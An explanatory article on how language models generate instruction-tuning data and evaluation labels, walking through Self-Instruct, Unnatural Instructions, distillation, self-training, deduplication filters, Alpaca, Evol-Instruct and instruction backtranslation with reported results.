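# Using Language Models to Generate Instruction Data and Evaluation Labels

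## What does it mean for a language model to supply training data and grades?

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. To turn one into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests, developers train it further on examples of good answers and grade what it then produces. People wrote the examples and gave the grades for the first such assistants, but language models now do much of both jobs. One model writes tasks and answers, the same model or another trains on them, and a model prompted to act as a judge scores the trained model's output.

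### From predicting text to following instructions

The first and by far the largest stage of training is pretraining, which uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web and books. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the passage.

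A pretrained model continues text, and continuing a request is often different from fulfilling it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, gives an example from OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", it might well produce "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and more requests of the same kind. This is a reasonable prediction, because such sentences do appear in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting a web page is a different goal from helping a user.

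Instruction tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on instructions paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rephrased more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them. The tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when tested on kinds of tasks it hadn't been tuned on, with no worked examples in either model's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues started from about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, then trained further on people's rankings of outputs. Their evaluators preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

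The tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that tuning mostly "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, which would explain how so little data had such a large effect. If that is right, the examples mainly have to show which of many possible continuations people want, rather than teach the model much new knowledge, and a model might be able to write such examples itself.

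Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-3 in *SELF-INSTRUCT*. Before tuning, GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100 on 119 language tasks, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. After training on instructions and answers it had generated itself, it scored 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. The increase probably overstates what the model learned, because untuned GPT-3 tended to repeat itself and run on, which lowers the score. Even an untuned model a sixteenth of its size scored 25.7.

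### The task, the answer and the label

Wang and colleagues define instruction data with the formula M(I, X) = Y, which means that the model M, given an instruction I and an input X, should produce the output Y. An input and its output form an instance. The input can be empty, as with the instruction "write an essay about school safety". A person or a model may then grade the output.

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, discuss an item that shows all the parts:

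| Part | Content | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Use a list of countries and capitals to work out which country each clue describes | Task |
| Input | "This capital city is on two different continents" | Task |
| Output | Istanbul, Turkey | Answer |
| Grade | Incorrect | Label |

An OpenAI model wrote the first three parts, and the researchers gave the grade. They marked the item incorrect because the input lacks the list that the instruction promises. They added that the answer fits the clue, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. They missed that the answer is wrong, because the capital of Turkey is Ankara.

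A model can supply questions, answers or labels without supplying the other two. People may write questions for a model to answer, or a model may grade answers that people wrote. Developers use the labels to choose training examples, to compare two models by win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's output), or to provide a score that training tries to raise. Researchers also use "label" for the correct class in a classification task, such as "positive" for a film review, and in that case the label is also the answer.

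In the InstructGPT project, contractors wrote the first prompts, wrote example answers, and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, and used its scores to guide the last stage of training, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the human grades were noisy too.

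### Why human-written data ran short

Wang and colleagues point out that writing instruction data by hand takes creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed guidelines for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room, an effort few university groups could pay for.

Recasting existing datasets as instructions, as Wei and colleagues did, is much cheaper, but it yields a narrow range of tasks because researchers had built those datasets around problems that are easy to score automatically. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of recast datasets, FLAN and T0, and compared the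 results with a GPT-3 tuned only on the contractors' answers, not on rankings. The FLAN model won 30% of its comparisons and the T0 model won 27%. The test favours OpenAI's data because its prompts came from the same source as OpenAI's training prompts, but that source was real use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that such collections can grow only so far, since a person wrote every example in them.

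The remaining source was real users' requests, which a company can collect only if people already use its product. OpenAI drew most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models, and it kept them private. Honovich and colleagues thought this mix of tasks was arguably more desirable than the academic one, but that no one could collect it without a live application and a large annotation budget. They instead had a model write the data from 15 hand-made examples.

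### Learning from a stronger model, or from oneself

The generator is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that trains on it. Training is called distillation when the generator is a different and usually stronger model, but the same model can also fill both roles and learn from its own outputs. Only distillation can bring in knowledge that the student lacks, though the data may look alike in both cases.

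Some of the evidence for this comes from giving models many tries at a problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only made a model more reliable, the original should catch up once k is large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. This distilled version stayed ahead at every value of k tested.

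That paper attributes the student's gains to new patterns of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes them to new knowledge, based on a more targeted experiment. It trained a student only on the teacher's responses to questions that the student could already sometimes answer correctly, which passes on the teacher's way of reasoning but few new facts. It compared this student with DeepSeek's own distilled model, which had reportedly trained on 800,000 responses, and concluded that knowledge made the difference to what the student could solve. The argument is good, but it assumes rather than shows that the 800,000 responses contained much that was new to the student.

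Distillation alone can bring a model roughly up to its teacher's level, but not much beyond it. The largest model in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) came close to DeepSeek-R1 by training on its outputs and passed it only after reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward strengthens the successful ones. The capability gained through distillation is still valuable enough to cause disputes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, though it calls distillation in general legitimate and widely used. In November 2026, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese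 models on American models' output.

A language model can improve by training on its own responses, even though this gives it no new information about the world. That limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain is computational. Models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one, so a model can generate N responses to a prompt, score each with its own measure of confidence, and train on the best. Afterwards it produces in one attempt what used to take N. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. Training only on these filtered responses works if the original model already assigns reasonable probability to good responses.

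Even the scoring step can be unnecessary. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking any of them. Its success rate on a coding test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, while adjusting the randomness of the original model never raised it above 43.5%. The training changed the model's token probabilities so that it made better use of an ability it already had. Their explanation is that at some points in a program only one token is right, while at others several would work, and no single randomness setting suits both. The solutions were sampled with unlikely tokens cut off, and training on them suppressed stray errors where only one token is right while keeping the alternatives where several would work.

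An outside check, such as running a program, adds information about which outputs are correct. However, it cannot produce a correct program that the model never writes. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found this limit in a small experiment. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short text-editing programs, an exact interpreter rejected the faulty ones, and the model trained on the rest. The trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts per problem, but in all four training runs it did worse with 64.

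*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that gains accumulate from round to round when the check on generated code is strict. This is compatible with Strozzi's result, since gains can add up for some time before they exceed what the original model could reach with many tries. Strozzi also cites work by Liu and colleagues, in which longer reinforcement learning produced a model that solved problems the original failed at every attempt. Strozzi attributes the difference to the kind of training. The small experiment imitated accepted programs for a few rounds and gave no bonus for exploration, while Liu and colleagues ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The exact check may also have played a part, since it reinforced only correct programs that the model could already reach. Researchers still dispute how far training with checkable rewards extends a model's reach. *Curriculum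 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out both positions and, as its title indicates, supports the more optimistic one.

### Earlier forms of the idea

In self-training, which long predates chat assistants, a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels as if they were true. Confident mistakes can spread from one round to the next, as *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) notes. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to match a stronger teacher's outputs or probabilities, and *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) credits it to Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and Kim and Rush in 2016. By 2021 researchers were prompting language models for whole datasets. *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models* (2021) produced sentence pairs labelled for similarity, and *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*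 (2021) found that results kept improving, though by less and less, as the model generated more data. *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write texts for a given class and trained another to classify using those texts. In *ZeroGen* (2022), 200,000 generated examples trained a better classifier than 6,900 human-labelled ones on one task and 2,500 on another, though human-labelled data still worked better on some other tasks. In this work people chose the task and the model generated examples, while methods from late 2022 had the model invent the tasks too.

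### How common the practice is in 2026

Nobody seems to have measured the share of training data that language models now write. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, call synthetic data "the dominant paradigm" for training models that write code, and Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, call it a key component of datasets for every stage of training, but these are informed impressions. The sizes of individual datasets are easier to establish. FinePhrase, released openly with *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), holds 486 billion tokens of text that a model rephrased from existing documents. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into billions of instruction and answer pairs, enough to pretrain a model on them from scratch.

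Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a judge against human judgments. Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers. In a sample of 110 papers, the models' final answer on whether a paper used a model judge matched the human answer 95% of the time.

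More recent figures cover narrower fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed 67 papers on how well models estimate their own uncertainty and found that 26 used a model as a judge. Of the 61 papers that used any automated judge, 14 compared its verdicts with human ones.

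## How does a model write its own instructions and examples?

GPT-3 tended to answer a request with more requests, which made it a poor assistant but useful for generating large numbers of tasks. Wang and colleagues used this tendency in Self-Instruct. They show GPT-3 a numbered list of tasks, let it continue the list, and have it write inputs and answers for the new tasks. They then train GPT-3 on the examples that pass some simple checks. Honovich and colleagues developed Unnatural Instructions in parallel, using far fewer human-written examples and a generator that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The difference in generators matters a good deal when interpreting the two results.

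### Inventing tasks

Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. They did not consult existing datasets, and they aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model. Of these tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small fixed set of labels. The choice of seeds matters because the model imitates the tasks in its prompt, so a prompt that contains programming tasks is more likely to produce further programming tasks.

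The seeds form the initial task pool. For each prompt, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. It numbers them 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 writes the ninth task and continues the list. The program stops it when it reaches number 16, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions. Those that pass the filters join the pool and can appear in later prompts.

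Wang and colleagues included the two generated instructions to promote diversity, since otherwise every prompt would draw on the same 175 tasks. The six human-written ones presumably keep the list from filling with nonsense over successive rounds, though they didn't test other mixtures in the paper.

### Writing inputs and answers

An instruction needs at least one instance before a model can train on it. The pipeline first asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, using a prompt with 31 labeled seed instructions, of which 12 are classification tasks and 19 are not. Detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread counts as classification, but ranking countries by population does not, because the possible answers are not a short list of labels.

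For tasks that are not classification, GPT-3 writes an input for the new instruction and then the output. The prompt contains complete examples from other tasks, such as an instruction to sort a list, followed by two lists and their sorted versions. If a task needs no input, GPT-3 writes only the output, as it did for 35,878 of the 82,439 instances in the final dataset.

This order worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. A language model writes from left to right, so when the sentence comes before the label, no earlier text requires it to contain an error, and most sentences in the pretraining text don't contain one. A student model trained on such data could do well by answering "correct" every time.

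Wang and colleagues therefore used an output-first order for classification. GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input for each. Once the text contains the label "ungrammatical", a faulty sentence becomes a likely continuation. GPT-3 uses this order only to generate the data; in training, the student still reads the input and predicts the label. With this order, a label is right only if GPT-3 writes an input that fits it. Wang and colleagues still list the difficulty of producing balanced labels among their method's limitations.

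### Removing near-copies

A model that keeps extending lists of tasks will produce many that are almost the same. Self-Instruct removes them with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, although other words may come in between. If the two texts have m and n words and the longest common subsequence has L words, then L/m is the share of the first text that matches and L/n is the share of the second. ROUGE-L combines the two shares as their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

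ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Suppose that the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words:

| New instruction | Words | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the sea | 7 | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 | Rejected |
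| Write a warning about the sea | 6 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | Rejected |
| Compose verses describing the ocean | 5 | 1 ("the") | 2/11 = 0.18 | Accepted |

The filter handles the first instruction correctly but gets the other two wrong. It rejects the warning about the sea because of its wording, even though a warning is a different task from a poem. The request for verses about the ocean passes easily, although it is the same task as the one in the pool. So a large number of accepted instructions does not by itself show that a model has invented many tasks.

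More recent pipelines usually compare meanings, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *STELLAR-E* (2026) calls removing duplicates this way standard practice. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for generating images, uses embeddings because overlap methods can drop prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. It treats two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their embeddings align, exceeds 0.8. Comparing every pair was infeasible for millions of prompts, so the filter compares prompts within groups and then makes a second pass across groups.

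Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates models in Russian, chooses one sensibly. After removing the closest pairs, it measures the similarity between expert-written instructions of the same type and uses the 95th percentile as its limit. A model judge then checks whether generated instructions above that limit are actually duplicates. Word overlap is still used too, probably because it takes little compute. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) applies a filter based on 5-grams, sequences of five consecutive words, which removed many of its generated conversations but few of its generated summaries.

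Self-Instruct's other filters are simple. They discard instructions that contain words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 could handle only text. They also discard very long or very short instructions, instances whose output repeats the input, and instances that have the same input but different outputs. No filter checks whether an answer is correct, and many incorrect answers stayed in the data.

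After filtering, Wang and colleagues had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, for which they paid OpenAI about $600. The answers were short, averaging 19 words. Some tasks were inventive. One was to write a letter from a cat's perspective, and in GPT-3's answer the cat complains that its owner has become less affectionate.

The last step was to train GPT-3 on its own data. Wang and colleagues joined each instruction to its input in several layouts, sometimes with a heading such as "Task:" and sometimes without, so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. They then trained it to produce the output, going through the data twice, which cost $338.

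### How well the self-trained model followed instructions

GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Wang and colleagues used 100 instances of each of the 119 tasks. InstructGPT-001, the early InstructGPT model, scored 40.8. The scores are again ROUGE-L, here comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, multiplied by 100.

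Under this formula, untuned GPT-3 lost so many points because it tended to keep writing after giving its answer. If the reference answer is the word "positive" and the model writes "positive" followed by 30 extra words, its ROUGE-L is 2/32, or about 6 out of 100.

Comparisons between tuned models are less exposed to this problem. GPT-3 scored 37.9 after training on 50,000 instances from the T0 collection of recast datasets, slightly below the 39.9 it scored after training on data it had generated. It scored 49.5 after training on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, which match the test in style and format, and 51.6 after training on both these tasks and the Self-Instruct data.

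Because these benchmark tasks come mostly from research and lean towards classification, some of the paper's authors also wrote 252 new instructions based on practical uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of them then rated the models' responses without knowing which model had written which. Wang and colleagues published these counts from one of the two raters:

| Model | Satisfying | Minor flaws | Significant errors | Irrelevant or invalid | Acceptable (first two columns) |
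|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 30% |
| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41% |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54% |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 64% |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 69% |
| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 83% |
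| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88% |

Models trained on T0 data and on Self-Instruct data had nearly equal benchmark scores, but the Self-Instruct model produced more than twice as many responses rated acceptable. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score by almost 12 points but lowered the share of acceptable responses from 64% to 54%. Training on academic tasks seems to have made the model better at those tasks but worse at the requests people might actually make.

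The two raters agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 for the four grades and 0.75 for the simpler question of whether a response was acceptable. However, the raters had helped develop the method, and people from the same laboratory had written both the seeds and the test instructions. On average, a seed's closest match among the 252 instructions had a ROUGE-L of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for its closest match in the benchmark. This probably gave Self-Instruct some advantage over the T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions data. The advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the overlap is low in absolute terms and the InstructGPT models, which had no connection to the seeds, did better still.

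### Fifteen examples and random sampling

Unnatural Instructions starts with 15 examples from the training portion of Super-NaturalInstructions, divided into five fixed sets of three. Each prompt contains one set, numbered, and ends with the heading "Example 4", and the generator writes the fourth example. Each example in the prompt has an instruction, an input and a field for constraints on the form of the answer, such as "The output should be 'Yes' or 'No'", but does not include the answer itself.

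With only five prompts for the whole dataset, the variety has to come from random sampling. Honovich and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.99. At each step, the generator takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99% and picks one at random in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes picks fairly unlikely words. Self-Instruct could use a much lower p of 0.5 for its instructions because it changed the eight tasks in the prompt each time.

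Randomness is useful for generating tasks but causes mistakes in the answers, so the pipeline generates answers in a separate step with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The prompt for this step contains the instruction, the input and the constraints, followed by "Output:".

Honovich and colleagues tested these choices by generating 2,000 examples under each variant and training Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model on each set. On validation tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the two-step method scored 46.9, compared with 45.2 when the generator wrote everything in one random pass. The constraints field made a larger difference. Withholding the constraints while the generator wrote answers lowered the score to 43.9, and removing the field altogether lowered it to 41.7.

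The wording around the examples mattered too. Simply numbering them gave a score of 48.7, while a longer prompt that described the job and ended with a command to write more tasks gave 46.9. Honovich and colleagues suspect that the command interrupted the pattern the model was continuing. One of the five sets of seeds also produced worse data, scoring 41.9 when the others scored between 46.0 and 46.9. Because the method uses so few seeds, the peculiarities of each one recur in many of the generated tasks. Only one of the three examples in the weakest set had constraints, and most of the tasks generated from the set had none.

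The pipeline filtered less strictly than Self-Instruct. It removed incomplete examples, copies of the seeds, exact duplicates and empty answers, but did not check for near-copies. This left 68,478 core examples, all in the stiff style of the seeds, where instructions tend to begin "In this task, you are given". A language model then rephrased each instruction, usually in two ways, to make the style less formal. For example, an instruction to determine whether a recipe is savoury or sweet became a casual question with the recipe in the middle. Where several core examples shared an instruction but had different inputs, the new phrasings could be used for all of them. This brought the total to 240,670 examples without any new answers.

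### Results against human-made data

Honovich and colleagues then trained T5 on equal amounts of generated data and human-made data from Super-NaturalInstructions. The benchmarks in the table include BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks given both in their original form and rewritten as questions, and LMentry, which tests elementary language skills.

| Training data for T5 | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0 test tasks | BIG-bench Hard, original | BIG-bench Hard, questions | LMentry |
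|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| 64,000 human-made examples | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 29.7 | 34.6 |
| 64,000 generated examples | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| All 240,670, with paraphrases | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 50.7 |

The human-made data was clearly better only on the benchmark built from the same collection. On the others, the generated data was about as good or better, even though a large share of it was wrong. The paraphrases helped most on benchmarks whose tasks come in formats that differ from the seeds', and they lowered the score on Super-NaturalInstructions, where keeping the seeds' format is an advantage. Paraphrases also helped on LMentry when the number of examples was equal, so the gain did not come only from having more data.

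FLAN-T5, which starts from the same kind of model, did better on BIG-bench Hard, scoring 39.3 on the original form and 40.0 on the questions. It also did slightly better on LMentry, scoring 52.2. But its developers trained it on more than 14 million examples, about 60 times as many. Honovich and colleagues estimate that a core example costs 2 cents, compared with at least 50 cents for one written by a person. For the same money, the generated data gave better results than human-written data, even on the Super-NaturalInstructions test.

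### Whose ability does the student learn?

The 15 seeds took about an hour of human work, but that doesn't include the work that had gone into the generator. Honovich and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, listed in the table of human ratings as InstructGPT-002, with 83% of its responses acceptable. Unnatural Instructions is therefore distillation, because T5 was trained on the output of a different model that could already follow instructions. Self-Instruct used untuned GPT-3 as both generator and student, so its data did not draw on a second model's ability. Self-Instruct's lead author accordingly presents the method as a demonstration of self-improvement in the dissertation *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025).

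Honovich and colleagues tested how much their generator's tuning mattered by replacing the tuned model with untuned GPT-3, again training T5 on 2,000 examples. The score fell only from 48.7 to 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the tasks and the tuned model answered them, but it fell to 4.1 when GPT-3 also wrote the answers. Apparently, an untuned model could invent tasks nearly as well as a tuned one but could not write usable answers.

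Differences in the prompts probably explain why this result seems to conflict with Self-Instruct, in which untuned GPT-3 wrote all the answers and the student still improved a great deal. Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 complete worked examples before asking for an answer and cut off the output as soon as GPT-3 began another task. The experiment with Unnatural Instructions gave GPT-3 only the new task and the word "Output:". Honovich and colleagues found that GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then repeated itself or went off topic, and they suggested that trimming the outputs might help. The score of 4.1 thus reflects GPT-3's inability to stop without examples more than its knowledge of the answers.

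A stronger model's answers add more than good formatting. Wang and colleagues kept the Self-Instruct tasks, had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the answers, and trained GPT-3 again. The share of responses with the top rating rose from 44% to 54%. This version is also distillation, although GPT-3 generated the tasks.

Both datasets soon did poorly when compared with others. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of a dozen instruction datasets. The Self-Instruct data made it worse on all five tests of knowledge, reasoning, multilingual question answering and programming. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 42.3 to 30.4, and its programming score from 28.6 to 12.5. Unnatural Instructions raised the MMLU score to 46.4 but lowered the other four scores.

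This doesn't contradict the original Self-Instruct result, because LLaMA was learning from GPT-3's answers rather than its own, and the tests measured specific skills more than willingness to carry out a request. Training on the human-made Super-NaturalInstructions also lowered LLaMA's score on school mathematics, from 14.5 to 4.0, a larger drop than either generated dataset caused. The answers in all three datasets are mostly very short, which may have discouraged the model from writing out the intermediate steps that the mathematics test calls for.

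## Where else can generated instructions come from?

Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions generate new tasks by having a model extend a list of examples. The new tasks resemble those examples, and the answers are short and often wrong. Since 2023, researchers have addressed these weaknesses by changing the source of the answers or the starting material for the instructions.

### A stronger model writes the answers

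*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the Self-Instruct approach but used a better model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write all the data. This model is listed as InstructGPT-003 in the earlier table of human ratings, where 88% of its responses were acceptable. It generated 52,000 instructions with answers from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds. The Stanford team then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on this data, which makes Alpaca a case of distillation.

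Generating the data cost less than $500 and training cost less than $100. According to the notes released with Stanford's code, each call to OpenAI's model returned 20 instructions with only one instance each, and the pipeline no longer treated classification tasks separately. The last of these savings removed Self-Instruct's remedy for unbalanced labels, which a tuned generator presumably needed less.

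Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on Self-Instruct's test instructions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The raters had built Alpaca themselves, and Taori and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. Despite the near-tie, they found that false statements seemed common in Alpaca's answers, even compared with text-davinci-003's. For example, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the city lost that status in 1974. Alpaca's answers were well written and fairly short, like those of its teacher, text-davinci-003.

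Nobody could use Alpaca commercially, because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only and OpenAI's terms prohibited the development of competing models. Taori and colleagues also thought their safety measures were inadequate for general use, and they later closed the public demo because of hosting costs and weaknesses in its content filters. The restrictions on commercial use gave other researchers a reason to look for methods that did not depend on a company's closed model.

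Choosing the seeds at random, as Alpaca does, may also limit variety. Citing earlier work, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* that random selection draws too often on the kinds of output the teacher produces most readily. They instead use the student's embeddings to map the available examples, pick two from a sparse region, and have the teacher write a new problem based on both. Trained on 1,000 generated examples, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 79.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.1% when the seeds were random.

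### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Most of Alpaca's instructions are easy, as are most that people write, perhaps because hard ones take expertise and effort. In *WizardLM* (2023), a team from Microsoft and Peking University had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, a method they named Evol-Instruct. For each instruction in each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random. Five are for making the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding material such as code or a database table. The sixth is for writing a completely new instruction in the same field that is on a rarer topic but no harder.

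A harder version may add only 10 to 20 words, because the team thought that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalise worse. Two rounds might change a simple request like this:

| Stage | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Start | Plan a day trip to Rome. |
| After adding a constraint | Plan a day trip to Rome for a family with a toddler. |
| After adding reasoning steps | Plan a day trip to Rome for a family with a toddler, work out the total walking distance, and explain which stop to drop if it exceeds five kilometres. |

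The prompt for new instructions might instead turn the first request into one for a day of birdwatching on a salt marsh.

ChatGPT then answers each rewritten instruction, and a filter checks whether the rewriting failed. It rejects the new version if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the old one, or if it contains leftover phrases from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejects answers that consist only of punctuation and very common words, and answers of fewer than 80 words that contain "sorry", since these usually mean that ChatGPT couldn't answer the request. After a rejection, the old instruction goes back into the pool to be rewritten again in the next round. The four rounds took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and brought the dataset to 250,000 instructions.

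This filter would not catch a wrong walking distance in the Rome example. Evol-Instruct makes the questions harder but uses the same model to answer them, so later rounds probably contain more wrong answers.

The team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of the examples and called the result WizardLM. They compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers to 218 new instructions, and WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. On Vicuna's 80 test questions, it was 3.8 points higher. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both training sets, so the difference probably comes mostly from the instructions.

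ChatGPT still beat WizardLM overall, winning 40.8% of comparisons to 28.0%, but on the hardest instructions the annotators preferred WizardLM by 42.9% to 35.0%. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated ChatGPT higher even on hard instructions, and rated WizardLM weak at code, mathematics and reasoning. The team attributes the disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting. That seems more likely than a small student model surpassing its teacher on the hardest tasks.

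### Starting from the answer

The web contains a lot of text that would make a good answer to some question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model generate the questions that such text might answer. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where developers create training pairs by having a model translate human-written sentences back into the source language.

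An ordinary instruction-following model learns p(y | x), the probability of an output y given an instruction x. Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA to predict the reverse, p(x | y), on 3,200 human-written pairs from the Open Assistant dataset. They then used this backward model to write an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from web pages, a step they call self-augmentation. For a passage on Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

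Other pairs fit less well. One passage describes a company's sports coaching programmes for people with disabilities. In the generated instruction, the company's owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The passage could go into such materials, but it gives no advice about them.

In the next step, self-curation, a LLaMA model picks out the better pairs. Li and colleagues did this in two iterations:

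1. They trained a model, M0, on the 3,200 human-written pairs in the usual direction. M0 rated every candidate pair on a five-point scale, and the top-rated pairs, together with the human-written ones, formed the training set for a new model, M1.
2. M1 rated the same candidates again. The 41,821 pairs that scored at least 4.5, again with the human-written ones, formed the training set for the final model, M2, which Li and colleagues named Humpback.

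The second iteration improves only the selection, since the backward model doesn't write new instructions. During training, a short sentence added to each example marks whether it comes from the human-written pairs or from the web, so the student can learn from the web text without always copying its style.

Models trained on unselected pairs did not improve, however many pairs Li and colleagues used. The selection didn't have to be very accurate, though. One author marked 20% of 250 test pairs as high quality. These high-quality pairs made up 44% of M0's choices, 52% of M1's and 88% of GPT-4's. M0 found 9% of all the high-quality pairs, M1 found 44% and GPT-4 found 92%.

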